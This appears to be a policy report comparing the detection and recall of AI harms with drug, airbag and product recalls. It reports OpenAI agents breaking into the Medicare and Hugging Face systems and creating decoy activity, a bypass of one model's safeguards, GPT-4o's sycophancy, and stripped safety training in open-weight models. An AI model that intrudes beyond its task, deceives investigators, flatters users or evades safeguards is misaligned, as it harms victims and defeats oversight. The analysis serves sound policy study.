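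The break-in happened on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline drawn from documents released to the Australian parliament, shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later. The team emailed the government agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, after another 29 days. OpenAI told ITPro, in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, that it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts". The email went to a public inbox that agency staff checked once a day. They saw it the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the website offline that evening. Anyone else who discovered the flaw in the 88 days after the break-in could have used it.

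Government systems had also missed the break-in. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The July attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers store and share AI models, was discovered much faster. AI agents got in by uploading a malicious dataset and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company noticed early the next week and announced the break-in on Thursday 16 July. Its monitoring software uses a language model to separate real warnings from everyday noise, as Help Net Security explains in *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). Hugging Face then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial AI services blocked some of this work because the records contained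 real attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison's summary of a talk by OpenAI, OpenAI's staff had learned of that role when they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face told them it had already cancelled the credentials because the attacker had used them.

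The fast response in July followed two months of missed warnings. Willison's timeline begins in early May, when agents started leaving one another messages in an internal software store. By late June they had taken control of it, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI revoked the stolen credentials and repaired the flaw, but the attack on Hugging Face began a week later. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* that agents had also been probing Hugging Face since 13 May. OpenAI had disclosed the theft of a user's credential that day, but an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found in September that the activity apparently went further. He thinks catching it in May could have prevented the July attack.

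Both break-ins, like a rare birth defect, could be recognized without a comparison group, because an outsider running commands on a private server is always a sign that something is wrong. Someone still has to be monitoring the server to notice. Hugging Face was watching its systems closely and suffered a large attack. The Medicare website was an outdated system, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of that break-in "relatively minor".

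Developers can search old records of what their models did, which gives them a great advantage over drug regulators. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by reviewing billions of past training and test runs. But it started the review only after the attack on Hugging Face, and outsiders have since found activity that it had missed or not fully described. For example, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised its AI had attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, only after an AI safety group had found the activity. Unlike drugs, agents can also mislead investigators. Hugging Face had to separate the real attack from decoy activity.

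The extent of the harm also took time to establish. In its September email, OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence of the agent accessing credentials, but by the end of the month it listed credentials among what the agent had retrieved from the Medicare site. The company itself decided when to report the incident. In November, Australia's government accepted recommendations that include mandatory reporting of such incidents, as ČT24 reports in *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament they would welcome a reporting requirement.

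### AI harms without a distinctive signal

Many possible harms from AI would be hard to notice because, like the heart attacks caused by rofecoxib, they would add to problems that are already common. If a chatbot wrongly reassures some people with chest pain, a few more of them will die of heart attacks. The developer may have a record of the conversation and the hospital a record of the death, but usually nobody has both. A doctor who prescribes a drug has at least some chance of seeing what happens to the patient. The same problem arises if chatbots make some users lonelier or some students learn less, because loneliness and poor exam results have many other causes. It is much easier to spot odd behaviour in the model itself, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to roll back a GPT-4o update within days in 2025.

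Other effects may take as long to appear as those of diethylstilbestrol. Junior programmers or doctors who rely on AI might never learn to catch its mistakes. With no rare disease to reveal the problem, employers might not find out until their experienced staff retire.

It can also be hard to identify the product. Someone may ask three chatbots the same question and remember only the answer. A programmer may copy code from a model, and an attacker may exploit a flaw in that code years later, when nobody remembers where it came from. Developers update their models often, so even someone who knows which service they used may not know which version caused the harm.

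The comparison group becomes smaller as more people use AI. Gans's assumption that wider use makes a harm easier to discover therefore fails for a common injury that people can detect only by comparing users with non-users. If *s* is the share of people using the product, and users and non-users are otherwise alike, the amount such a comparison can reveal is proportional to:

*s* × (1 − *s*)

When nobody can explain how a product causes harm, researchers can look for the harm by comparing people who use the product with people who don't. The variance in use, which is the share of users multiplied by the share of non-users, is greatest, at 0.25, when half the population uses the product. It falls to 0.09 when 90% do and to about 0.01 when 99% do. When everyone uses it, researchers can only compare the present with the past or with other countries, which will also differ in many other ways.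 Rapid adoption therefore eventually makes this kind of harm harder to detect.

AI may also affect people who never use it. A company that screens applications with a model may reject a job applicant, and a voter may read false stories that a model wrote. Comparing users with non-users would then understate the harm, because both groups are exposed.

### Evidence that would settle the question

For distinctive harms such as break-ins, the most useful figure would be the share that developers miss. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff for an urgent review. Outside testers could check this claim by staging similar break-ins during training without warning the monitoring team, then counting how many the team catches and how quickly.

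Researchers could also estimate the number of undiscovered incidents by comparing two independent searches, a method that ecologists use to count animals:

estimated total = (found by the company × found by outsiders) ÷ found by both

Suppose a company finds 60 incidents and outside researchers find 40, with 24 on both lists. Together they have found 76. The capture-recapture formula estimates a total of 100 (60 × 40 ÷ 24), so about 24 remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same conspicuous cases. The method requires developers to give outsiders enough access to search properly, and to publish when each incident happened, when someone noticed it and when the victim was told.

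To detect common injuries, developers could give a new feature to a random half of their users first. With users' permission, researchers could compare the two groups' health or exam results. A trial with 160,000 people in each group would be enormous for a drug company but small for a popular chatbot. Detecting slow harms would require withholding the feature from one group for years, which few companies would accept while rivals offered it to everyone.

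If staged break-ins set off alarms within hours and outside searches found few problems that developers didn't already know about, developers could reasonably count on noticing that kind of harm in time. Those results would not justify the same confidence about effects on learning, health or employment, which only long-term comparisons could reveal. Without such comparisons, a developer cannot treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its product is safe.

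## Whether products and hosted AI models can be taken back from users

Noticing a harm does little good if people keep using the product. The recovered share, *r*, is the fraction of continuing harm that a recall stops. Regulators rarely measure it. They count bottles returned or cars repaired, and those counts can differ a lot from the harm prevented.

Suppose a carmaker repairs 80% of its faulty cars at a steady pace over four years, and the cars stay on the road for eight. The share of cars repaired averages 40% over the first four years and stays at 80% over the last four, so the recall prevents only 60% of the harm. It prevents less if the cars that nobody brings in are the most dangerous.

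### A poison traced bottle by bottle

In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping Elixir Sulfanilamide, a raspberry-flavoured liquid form of a drug for infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and the law did not require it to. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the FDA got the elixir back.

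Doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths to the American Medical Association on 11 October, and its laboratory soon identified the poison. Massengill sent telegrams to more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors, asking for the product back but not mentioning that it could kill. The FDA made the company send a stronger message, then assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search. At one business they went through 20,000 sales slips. One salesman in Texas revealed where his stock had gone only after the state authorities jailed him. Some druggists had never known their customers' names, and one prescription identified the patient only as "Betty Jane, 9 months old". A woman who claimed to have destroyed her bottle had thrown it, unbroken, into an alley.

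The searchers recovered 234 gallons and one pint of the 240 gallons of elixir sulfanilamide, or 97.6%. The Secretary of Agriculture told Congress that 228 gallons had been recovered, according to the American Council on Science and Health. EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* gives the same amount for the end of October, so he probably spoke before the search ended.

The roughly six gallons that were not recovered killed more than 100 people. The American Council on Science and Health cites an estimate that the whole supply could have killed as many as 4,000, which is roughly consistent with the number of deaths per gallon drunk. The recall therefore prevented most of the possible deaths. But the 97.6% recovered includes both untouched stock in shops and bottles from patients' homes, and the share recovered from patients must have been lower. The inspectors also had unusual advantages.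 The elixir came from one company, in 633 shipments, and had been on sale for about five weeks.

### Takata's airbags

An airbag inflates because a small chemical charge burns quickly. In inflators made by the Japanese company Takata, heat and humidity could break the chemical down over several years until the inflator exploded and threw metal fragments into the car. Recalls cover about 67 million of these inflators in the United States and more than 100 million worldwide.

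John Buretta, a lawyer, monitored the American recalls of Takata airbags under an agreement between the company and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for road safety. Carmakers repaired the riskiest of 12 groups of vehicles first. In *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls*, Buretta (2020) reported 79% completion across the first ten groups, which he called historically high for a recall of that size, especially one of older cars. But the repairs had taken years. According to NHTSA, none of the 12 carmakers with vehicles in the three most urgent groups met the first deadline, at the end of 2017.

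More than 5 million American vehicles still carried the inflators in February 2026, according to *225,000 More Vehicles Receive "Do Not Drive" Warning for Takata Airbags* (2026), a press release from CARFAX, which sells vehicle histories. Stellantis, the owner of Chrysler, had completed about 95% of its recall and told the remaining owners to stop driving their vehicles, according to The Independent's *Urgent ‘do not drive’ warning issued to owners of 225,000 older vehicles*. By then, American deaths linked to the inflators had risen to 28, from 18 in Buretta's report.

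Some owners are hard to reach. One driver died in Kentucky in a 2002 Honda recalled in 2011. Honda had tried more than 300 times to contact the owner, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022). Even a warning that reaches the owner may not be enough, since NHTSA reported a death in a Ford Ranger that was already under a "do not drive" warning.

In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million more vehicles (bdnews24, *Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk*, 2026). None of their inflators had ruptured, and all contained a drying agent that was missing from the inflators in every fatal case. The companies acted before anyone was hurt because engineers understood how the chemical in the inflators decays and could simulate its ageing. Nobody can yet predict failures this way in a technology that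 is still unexplained. Some of the recalled inflators had been fitted as repairs under earlier Takata recalls (ConsumerAffairs, *Toyota recalls more than 314,000 vehicles over potentially deadly airbag defect*), so a few owners will have to bring the same car back a second time.

### What gets an owner to respond

Most car recalls have a lower completion rate than Takata's. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives an average of 65.8% for American vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. The rate is about 87% for cars up to three years old, since dealers service new cars under warranty and know who owns them. It falls as cars age because they change hands and their owners use independent garages.

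A carmaker has to send each owner a recall letter but may not know where to send it. In older recalls, up to 30% of unrepaired vehicles have a new owner or address every year. Recalls of older cars that relied on the usual letters tended to stop at about 60% completion. Buretta found that past 60%, official registration records are wrong for about half of the remaining vehicles. In his trials, other records, such as utility bills and garage invoices, identified the right owner up to 45% of the time.

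People who get the letter may not understand it or believe it. Many Takata owners thought the airbag might simply fail to inflate, and some took the letters for a scam. Plain words such as "kill" and "explode" worked better than "defective". Owners also responded more often when the warning came from someone other than the carmaker:

- Letters from state motor-vehicle departments produced repair rates two to three times as high as the carmakers' notices alone.
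- About 37,000 emails from a Virginia toll-road authority and its partners led to completion rates eight to ten times those of other methods.
- One carmaker that wrote to owners jointly with an insurer had a completion rate 350% higher than usual.

These multiples come from trials by carmakers and public bodies, and they are large partly because ordinary letters have so little effect late in a recall. In NHTSA's grant programme, four states notified owners of 9.5 million outstanding recalls, and nearly 2 million repairs followed, about one for every five recalls. NHTSA admits that there is no body of peer-reviewed research on the subject.

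Even a free recall repair takes up the owner's time. About 40% of owners in a 2018 survey gave inconvenience as their main reason for not having the repair done. Sending mechanics to owners' homes, lending cars and opening in the evening have all worked well. Intensive effort can raise the repair rate quickly. Among the 2006 Ford Rangers under a "do not drive" warning, the share repaired rose from 6% to 82% between January and October 2018, according to NHTSA.

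Australia temporarily refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags, and its recall reached 99.9% completion. In the US, NHTSA cannot force owners to have a repair done, and federal law lets dealers sell used cars with outstanding recalls. ClubAlfa's *Takata, millions of "ticking timebombs" are still on US roads* reports that in December 2026 Eric Green, who runs a compensation fund for Takata's victims, asked the states to make registration depend on the repair. The objection is that older cars more often belong to poorer people, who may have no other way to get to work, so a government that wants a near-complete recall may have to take the product away from people who need it.

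### Pushchairs, heaters and other household goods

Few makers of household goods know who bought their products. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65% for 865 recalls overseen by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the American regulator for such goods. The rate is the share of recalled units that were refunded, replaced or repaired. It includes stock that was still with manufacturers and shops, which is far easier to collect, so it can't be compared directly with the similar figure for cars.

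Companies recover much less from people's homes. The American campaign group Kids In Danger obtained the recall plans for children's products and found that companies had recovered or repaired only 22% of the units that consumers held (*New KID Reports Show Urgent Improvements Needed in the Children's Product Recall*, 2024). Registria (2018), which sells product-registration services, cites CPSC correction rates of 6% for recalls announced only by press release and 50% for those in which the company contacted buyers directly. Registria has a commercial interest in that comparison, but Williams also concludes that direct notice works best. Differences between the products probably explain part of the gap, because companies are more likely to have buyers' addresses for expensive goods, which people are also more likely to return.

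The correction rate can also make a recall look worse than it was. A pushchair that a family threw away years ago can no longer hurt anyone, but it still counts as uncorrected. Congress's audit office, the GAO, has criticised the CPSC for relying on this one measure. It also found that only 61% of firms had sent in more than three quarters of their required progress reports.

| Recall | Share recovered or repaired | What the share includes |
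|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 97.6% | Unsold stock and patients' bottles |
| Takata airbags, Australia | 99.9% | Affected vehicles |
| Takata airbags, United States, to December 2020 | 79% | The ten most urgent groups |
| American vehicle recalls, 2012–2022 | 65.8% | All affected vehicles |
| American household goods, 2014–2016 | 65% | Unsold stock and consumers' units |
| American children's products | 22% | Consumers' units only |

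### When removal is itself dangerous

A surgeon can remove a faulty implant only by operating again. In October 2007 Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis leads, the wires that connect an implanted defibrillator to the heart, because some were breaking. About 268,000 were already in patients. In 2009 Medtronic said that the leads might have contributed to 13 deaths, four of which happened while doctors were trying to remove a lead.

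Whether to remove the device depends on how long the patient would otherwise keep it. If removing it kills one patient in 200, and leaving it in kills one in 2,000 each year, removal is safer only for someone likely to keep it for more than ten years. Leaving it in is usually safer for an older patient. The FDA reasoned similarly in 2019, when Allergan recalled a type of textured breast implant linked to a rare cancer. Hospitals returned their unused stock, but the agency did not advise women without symptoms to have their implants removed.

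A well-run recall of an implant may leave nearly all the devices in use. It stops new patients from receiving the device and alerts doctors to monitor patients who already have it. Doctors can still recover some devices if they catch failures early.

### Repairs sent over a network

Some recalled products can now be fixed with a software update instead of being returned. In 2017 the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 pacemakers with a security flaw that could have let an attacker reprogram them. Patients kept their pacemakers and went to a clinic for an update that took about three minutes.

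Carmakers can often fix recalled cars without a visit to the dealer. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States because its Autopilot driver-assistance system did too little to make drivers pay attention. It sent the cars new software over the air. Missing addresses, busy owners and distant dealers limit ordinary recalls, but they hardly matter when the carmaker can update the car directly.

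In April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the repair worked, after crashes involving cars that had received the update. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part. A completion rate of nearly 100% therefore shows only that the cars received the software. Measuring how much harm the update prevented requires comparing crashes before and after it.

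A company can disable a connected product remotely, but people's reliance on the product can be an obstacle. Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 phone in 2016 because the batteries caught fire, and some of the replacement phones caught fire too. By December, Americans had returned about 93% of their Note 7s. Samsung then prepared an update that could have disabled nearly all the remaining phones at once by stopping them from charging. The phone network Verizon at first refused to send it, because customers travelling over the holidays might have had no other phone to call for help.

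### Recalls of medical devices that use AI

In a 2025 paper in *JAMA Health Forum*, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues studied 950 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices, in 182 recalls. Wrong diagnoses or measurements were the most common reason. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices that the makers had not tested on patients.

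This fits the case for small trials, because many of the faults showed up soon after real use began, and clinical testing might have caught some of them sooner. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the devices are, because an American recall may be only a minor correction, and a company that monitors its product closely may issue more recalls than one that doesn't. We also can't estimate *r* from a count of recalls, because it doesn't include the number of faulty devices that stayed in use.

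### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that it had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including plainly bad ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

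OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, and it had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI thought a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem, since people often reward answers that please them, but it did not need to be sure of the cause to reverse the change.

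The rollback reached nearly all of ChatGPT's about 500 million weekly users within five days of the model's release. No car recall has been nearly as fast. But the rollback could not undo decisions people had made on the model's advice, and the version it restored was also somewhat inclined to flatter users.

It was also an easy case because OpenAI had kept a recent version that did the same job, so users lost almost nothing and few objected. Removing a model altogether is harder, as the company found when it later retired GPT-4o.

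### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two models with the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, when Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, the US government issued an export-control order that barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted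 the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after nearly three weeks.

Anthropic stopped supplying the model within a day, and users could not ignore the recall as car owners can. But like the carmakers, it lacked some of the records it needed. It could reach every user at once but could not tell which ones the order covered, so it had to withdraw the model from many people the government had not asked it to cut off.

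Anthropic and the government describe the danger differently. According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the weakness. The company calls this "routine defensive cybersecurity work". The government cited national security. In a letter to Anthropic on 26 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, explained more about how the dispute ended than about why the model had to be withdrawn. He wrote that the two sides had made "significant progress" and that the company was committed to working on standards for security testing.

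There is little independent evidence to decide between the two accounts. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes what the researchers obtained as information about how to conduct a cyberattack, a darker view than Anthropic's. It also discloses that Andrew Ng, the company's founder, sits on Amazon's board. Android Authority's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (2026) mostly repeats Anthropic's explanation, so it adds no separate support. Anthropic is also the source for the report that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. Both descriptions of the bypass could be accurate, since a defender and an attacker begin by looking for the same weaknesses.

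Anthropic repaired the model before bringing it back by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, and these go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead. Some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at programming and refused basic questions about biology.

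### Withdrawing a model and withdrawing a capability

Anthropic also tried the disputed tasks on weaker models. Several of them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same weaknesses. Every model it tested, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. All of these models stayed available while Fable 5 was off.

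If that finding is right, the suspension removed a model from the market without removing the capability that had alarmed the government. A rough way to put this is:

capability withdrawn = share of access stopped × share of users with no equally good substitute

A company that hosts an AI model can withdraw it from almost all users. But if nine in ten would-be attackers can do the same thing with another model, even a complete withdrawal prevents only a tenth of the harm. Recalls of faulty airbags are different because a driver who gives one up has no reason to look for another faulty one.

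Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to publish this comparison, and it won't be settled until outsiders have repeated it. Even then, it would cover only the tasks in Amazon's report. A model that matches another on a few known weaknesses may be far worse at finding new ones or combining them into a full attack.

Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software weaknesses better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If so, suspending it did take a capability away from the organisations using it, which were defenders the company had chosen. A government could therefore gain a lot by recalling the first model to reach a dangerous ability, but the value of a recall falls as rival developers catch up, however well the recall itself works.

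### Who can order a withdrawal

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also request changes to make the model comply with the law or to reduce a serious risk across the EU. Before making a request, it may hold talks with the provider and accept binding promises instead. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

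The Commission could begin enforcing these rules only on 2 August 2026, so there is hardly any record of how it uses them. The Act defines recall for AI systems but not for models. This omission matters mainly for open-weight models.

In the United States, NHTSA can order a carmaker to recall cars with dangerous software, and the FDA can do the same for medical devices. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has made companies delete algorithms they built with improperly obtained data. None of these agencies has a general power to order the withdrawal of an AI model because it is dangerous.

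In the Fable 5 case the government used export controls instead, which fitted the problem badly. If the model was dangerous, an American criminal could have misused it as easily as a foreign one. The FDA had a similar problem in 1937. It could not seize Elixir Sulfanilamide for being poisonous, because selling a poisonous drug was legal. It relied on the label instead, since an "elixir" should contain alcohol and this one had none. Ballentine notes that if its maker, Massengill, had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to ensure it was recovered. Congress passed a drug-safety law the following year.

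*Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the order as the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model, which is true only of a worldwide suspension. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. It restored access after giving users more information and more control over their data. Italy also used a law written for another purpose, but that law at least matched the authority's complaint, which was about privacy.

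Anthropic itself asks for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all leading developers and a transparent process for government decisions about releases. A clear legal test would also help users such as hospitals and banks, which cannot plan for a withdrawal without knowing what might trigger one. But if the process is long, officials may act too late. A law could allow an immediate suspension for a short fixed period and require published evidence before any extension.

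### Measuring a recall of a hosted model

The outcomes of both AI cases suggest that a developer can recall a hosted model quickly, but they do not show how quickly it could do so if customers and cloud companies resisted. Regulators could find out before an emergency, much as hospitals test their backup generators. A developer could switch off a model for an hour without notice and publish how long it took until every request failed. The test should include copies that run on other companies' servers. Anthropic sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, and after the June suspension it restored access through its own services first.

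To estimate how much capability a recall removes, an independent laboratory could give the same tasks to the suspended model and to its best available substitutes. It should choose tasks the developer has not seen, and include long attacks as well as single steps. Developers could also check whether blocked users move to other services. If a user whom Anthropic blocks for attempted misuse appears on a rival's service the next day, the two companies could compare records, provided the law allows it.

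For physical products, the most useful experiment would be for carmakers to choose at random which owners receive which kind of recall notice. This would cost little, because carmakers already send millions of letters and emails. It would show how much of the success of toll-road emails or insurers' letters is due to the message and how much to the owners who happened to receive it. Regulators could then publish the number of injuries involving unrecovered products beside the completion rate, so that people could compare recalls by the harm they prevent.

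## Whether published model weights can be recalled

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 within a day because it was a hosted model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that power. If the European Commission requested a recall, the developer could do little except delete its own copy and ask other people to delete theirs.

### Why copies stay in use

A copy of a model's weights works exactly as well as the original. The largest model in Meta's LLaMA family of 2023 had 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Anyone can check that a stranger's copy is identical to the one the developer published by comparing short digital fingerprints calculated from the files' contents.

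Carmakers start a recall with registration records, even if many are out of date. A developer that publishes weights often has little more than a download count, which doesn't show how many copies exist, because one user may download the same file many times or share a single download with many others. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025, had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. They contrast this model with a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, which OpenAI could reverse because it hosted the model.

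An open-weight model also runs without a connection to its developer, so the developer cannot send a repair the way Tesla did. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that people who want to exploit a flaw have good reason not to install the corrected version.

Users also modify the weights. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, produces a new file with a different fingerprint. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Anyone recalling the original would have to decide which modified versions to include and then find them. Researchers can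 sometimes work out which model a modified version came from, or hide an identifying mark in the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) accepts that people can defeat both methods with some effort.

Some of these descendants lack the original's safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports that thousands of versions without safeguards are available on Hugging Face. Once someone publishes such a version, others can download it without having the skill to make one.

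### What deleting the original page achieves

When Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023, it offered the weights only to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to copies that anyone could download through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server to switch off. Meta sent copyright notices to websites that hosted copies or download tools, and some of the links disappeared. By then programmers had written software that ran the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop. In July Meta published a successor, Llama 2, that almost anyone could download.

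In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator that it had deliberately published, from its page on Hugging Face. Programs that downloaded the files from that page stopped working until someone changed the address they used. Volunteers put an identical copy on the same website.

Deleting model weights from the official page inconveniences people who rely on that page, and it may discourage companies that want a supported product. It doesn't remove existing copies, and it hardly slows anyone determined to find one. The recovered share, *r*, may be a little above zero, but the people deletion stops are probably the least dangerous.

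Other companies can do more than the developer. If Hugging Face and similar sites removed every recognisable copy, casual users would have much more trouble finding one. The largest models need expensive computers, which many users rent, and their owners could refuse to run a particular model. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. These measures restrict access without retrieving any copies, and they become weaker as ordinary computers improve.

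### GPT-2 and release in stages

In an early example of staged release, OpenAI published GPT-2, a model that could write fluent paragraphs, one version at a time so that it could still decide whether to release the larger ones. In February 2019 it published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the largest to produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

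OpenAI could not take back any version of GPT-2 it had published, but until November 2019 it could still withhold the next one. Each stage was a kind of trial, but it limited the model's ability rather than the number of users. Such a trial can miss a harm that only the larger model can cause. Others could also end the trial by publishing a comparable model. In August 2019 two recent graduates published one the same size as the largest GPT-2, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

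OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, on servers it controlled, and did not publish another open-weight language model until gpt-oss. Staged release returned in August 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Selected partners tested it first, and the company published the weights about two weeks later. A researcher quoted in The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* believed that no Chinese developer had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying the release of weights.

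Two weeks gives defenders time to repair some flaws, but it is much shorter than the nine months OpenAI spent releasing GPT-2. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. It can enforce that rule on its own service, but not on downloaded copies of the weights.

### The case for treating publication as final

Hardly anyone disputes that publishing model weights is irreversible. Seger and colleagues wrote that there is no "undo" function if serious harm appears, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses nearly the same words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, states that nobody can recall released weights. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which staff at Z.ai helped to write, describes open-weight releases as "one-directional", although Z.ai publishes weights itself. The AI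 Frontiers article argues for more openness but also says that withdrawal may be impossible.

The argument for caution is that a company can publish its weights next year if it keeps them private now, but cannot withdraw them once published, so waiting has a quasi-option value. A recall of published weights is unlikely to come close to the two-thirds threshold in the earlier two-period example.

Seger and colleagues conclude that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, at least initially, but expect that publication may become safe once society has better defences. Tse and colleagues add that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a skilled and well-funded group could make it do after modifying it. Filters and account bans can reduce the risk from a hosted model, so a capability that is acceptable behind those controls may be too dangerous to publish.

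A product that cannot be recalled can still be worth releasing, as the two-period example showed when the possible loss was small. Open weights let outside researchers inspect a model, hospitals keep patient data on their own machines, and people adapt a model to a language its developer ignored. The dispute is mainly about how much harm publication adds, and whether anything other than a recall can limit it.

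### Comparing a model with what people already have

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should measure a model's marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools. A chatbot that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk if the same instructions are in any library. They wanted analysts to identify a particular threat, establish how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and only then estimate what an open model changes. They found that research at the time was too weak to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes high-level agreement on evaluating openness by marginal risk.

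Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous someone else could make it, then compared it with existing models. On one set of biology questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). OpenAI decided that publication would add little danger.

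That is a reasonable use of the method, but Petropoulos and colleagues call the standard a moving target because each developer compares its model with the latest alternatives, including other developers' newly published open-weight models. If each of ten successive releases raises the number of successful attacks by 5%, every developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference, but together the releases raise the number by 63%. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

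The comparison also depends on timing. If another company will publish an equally capable model in six months anyway, a developer that publishes today is responsible for only six months of extra misuse. But if every company reasons this way, they may all publish models that each would have withheld if it had expected the others to wait.

### Other defences, and the value of a model nobody can withdraw

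Like Kapoor and Narayanan, the AI Frontiers article proposes relying on defences elsewhere in society, such as banks that block suspicious payments. It argues that governments should restrict openness only when they have good evidence of an unacceptable risk. Open models can also help with defence. Hugging Face used one, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to investigate the July break-in.

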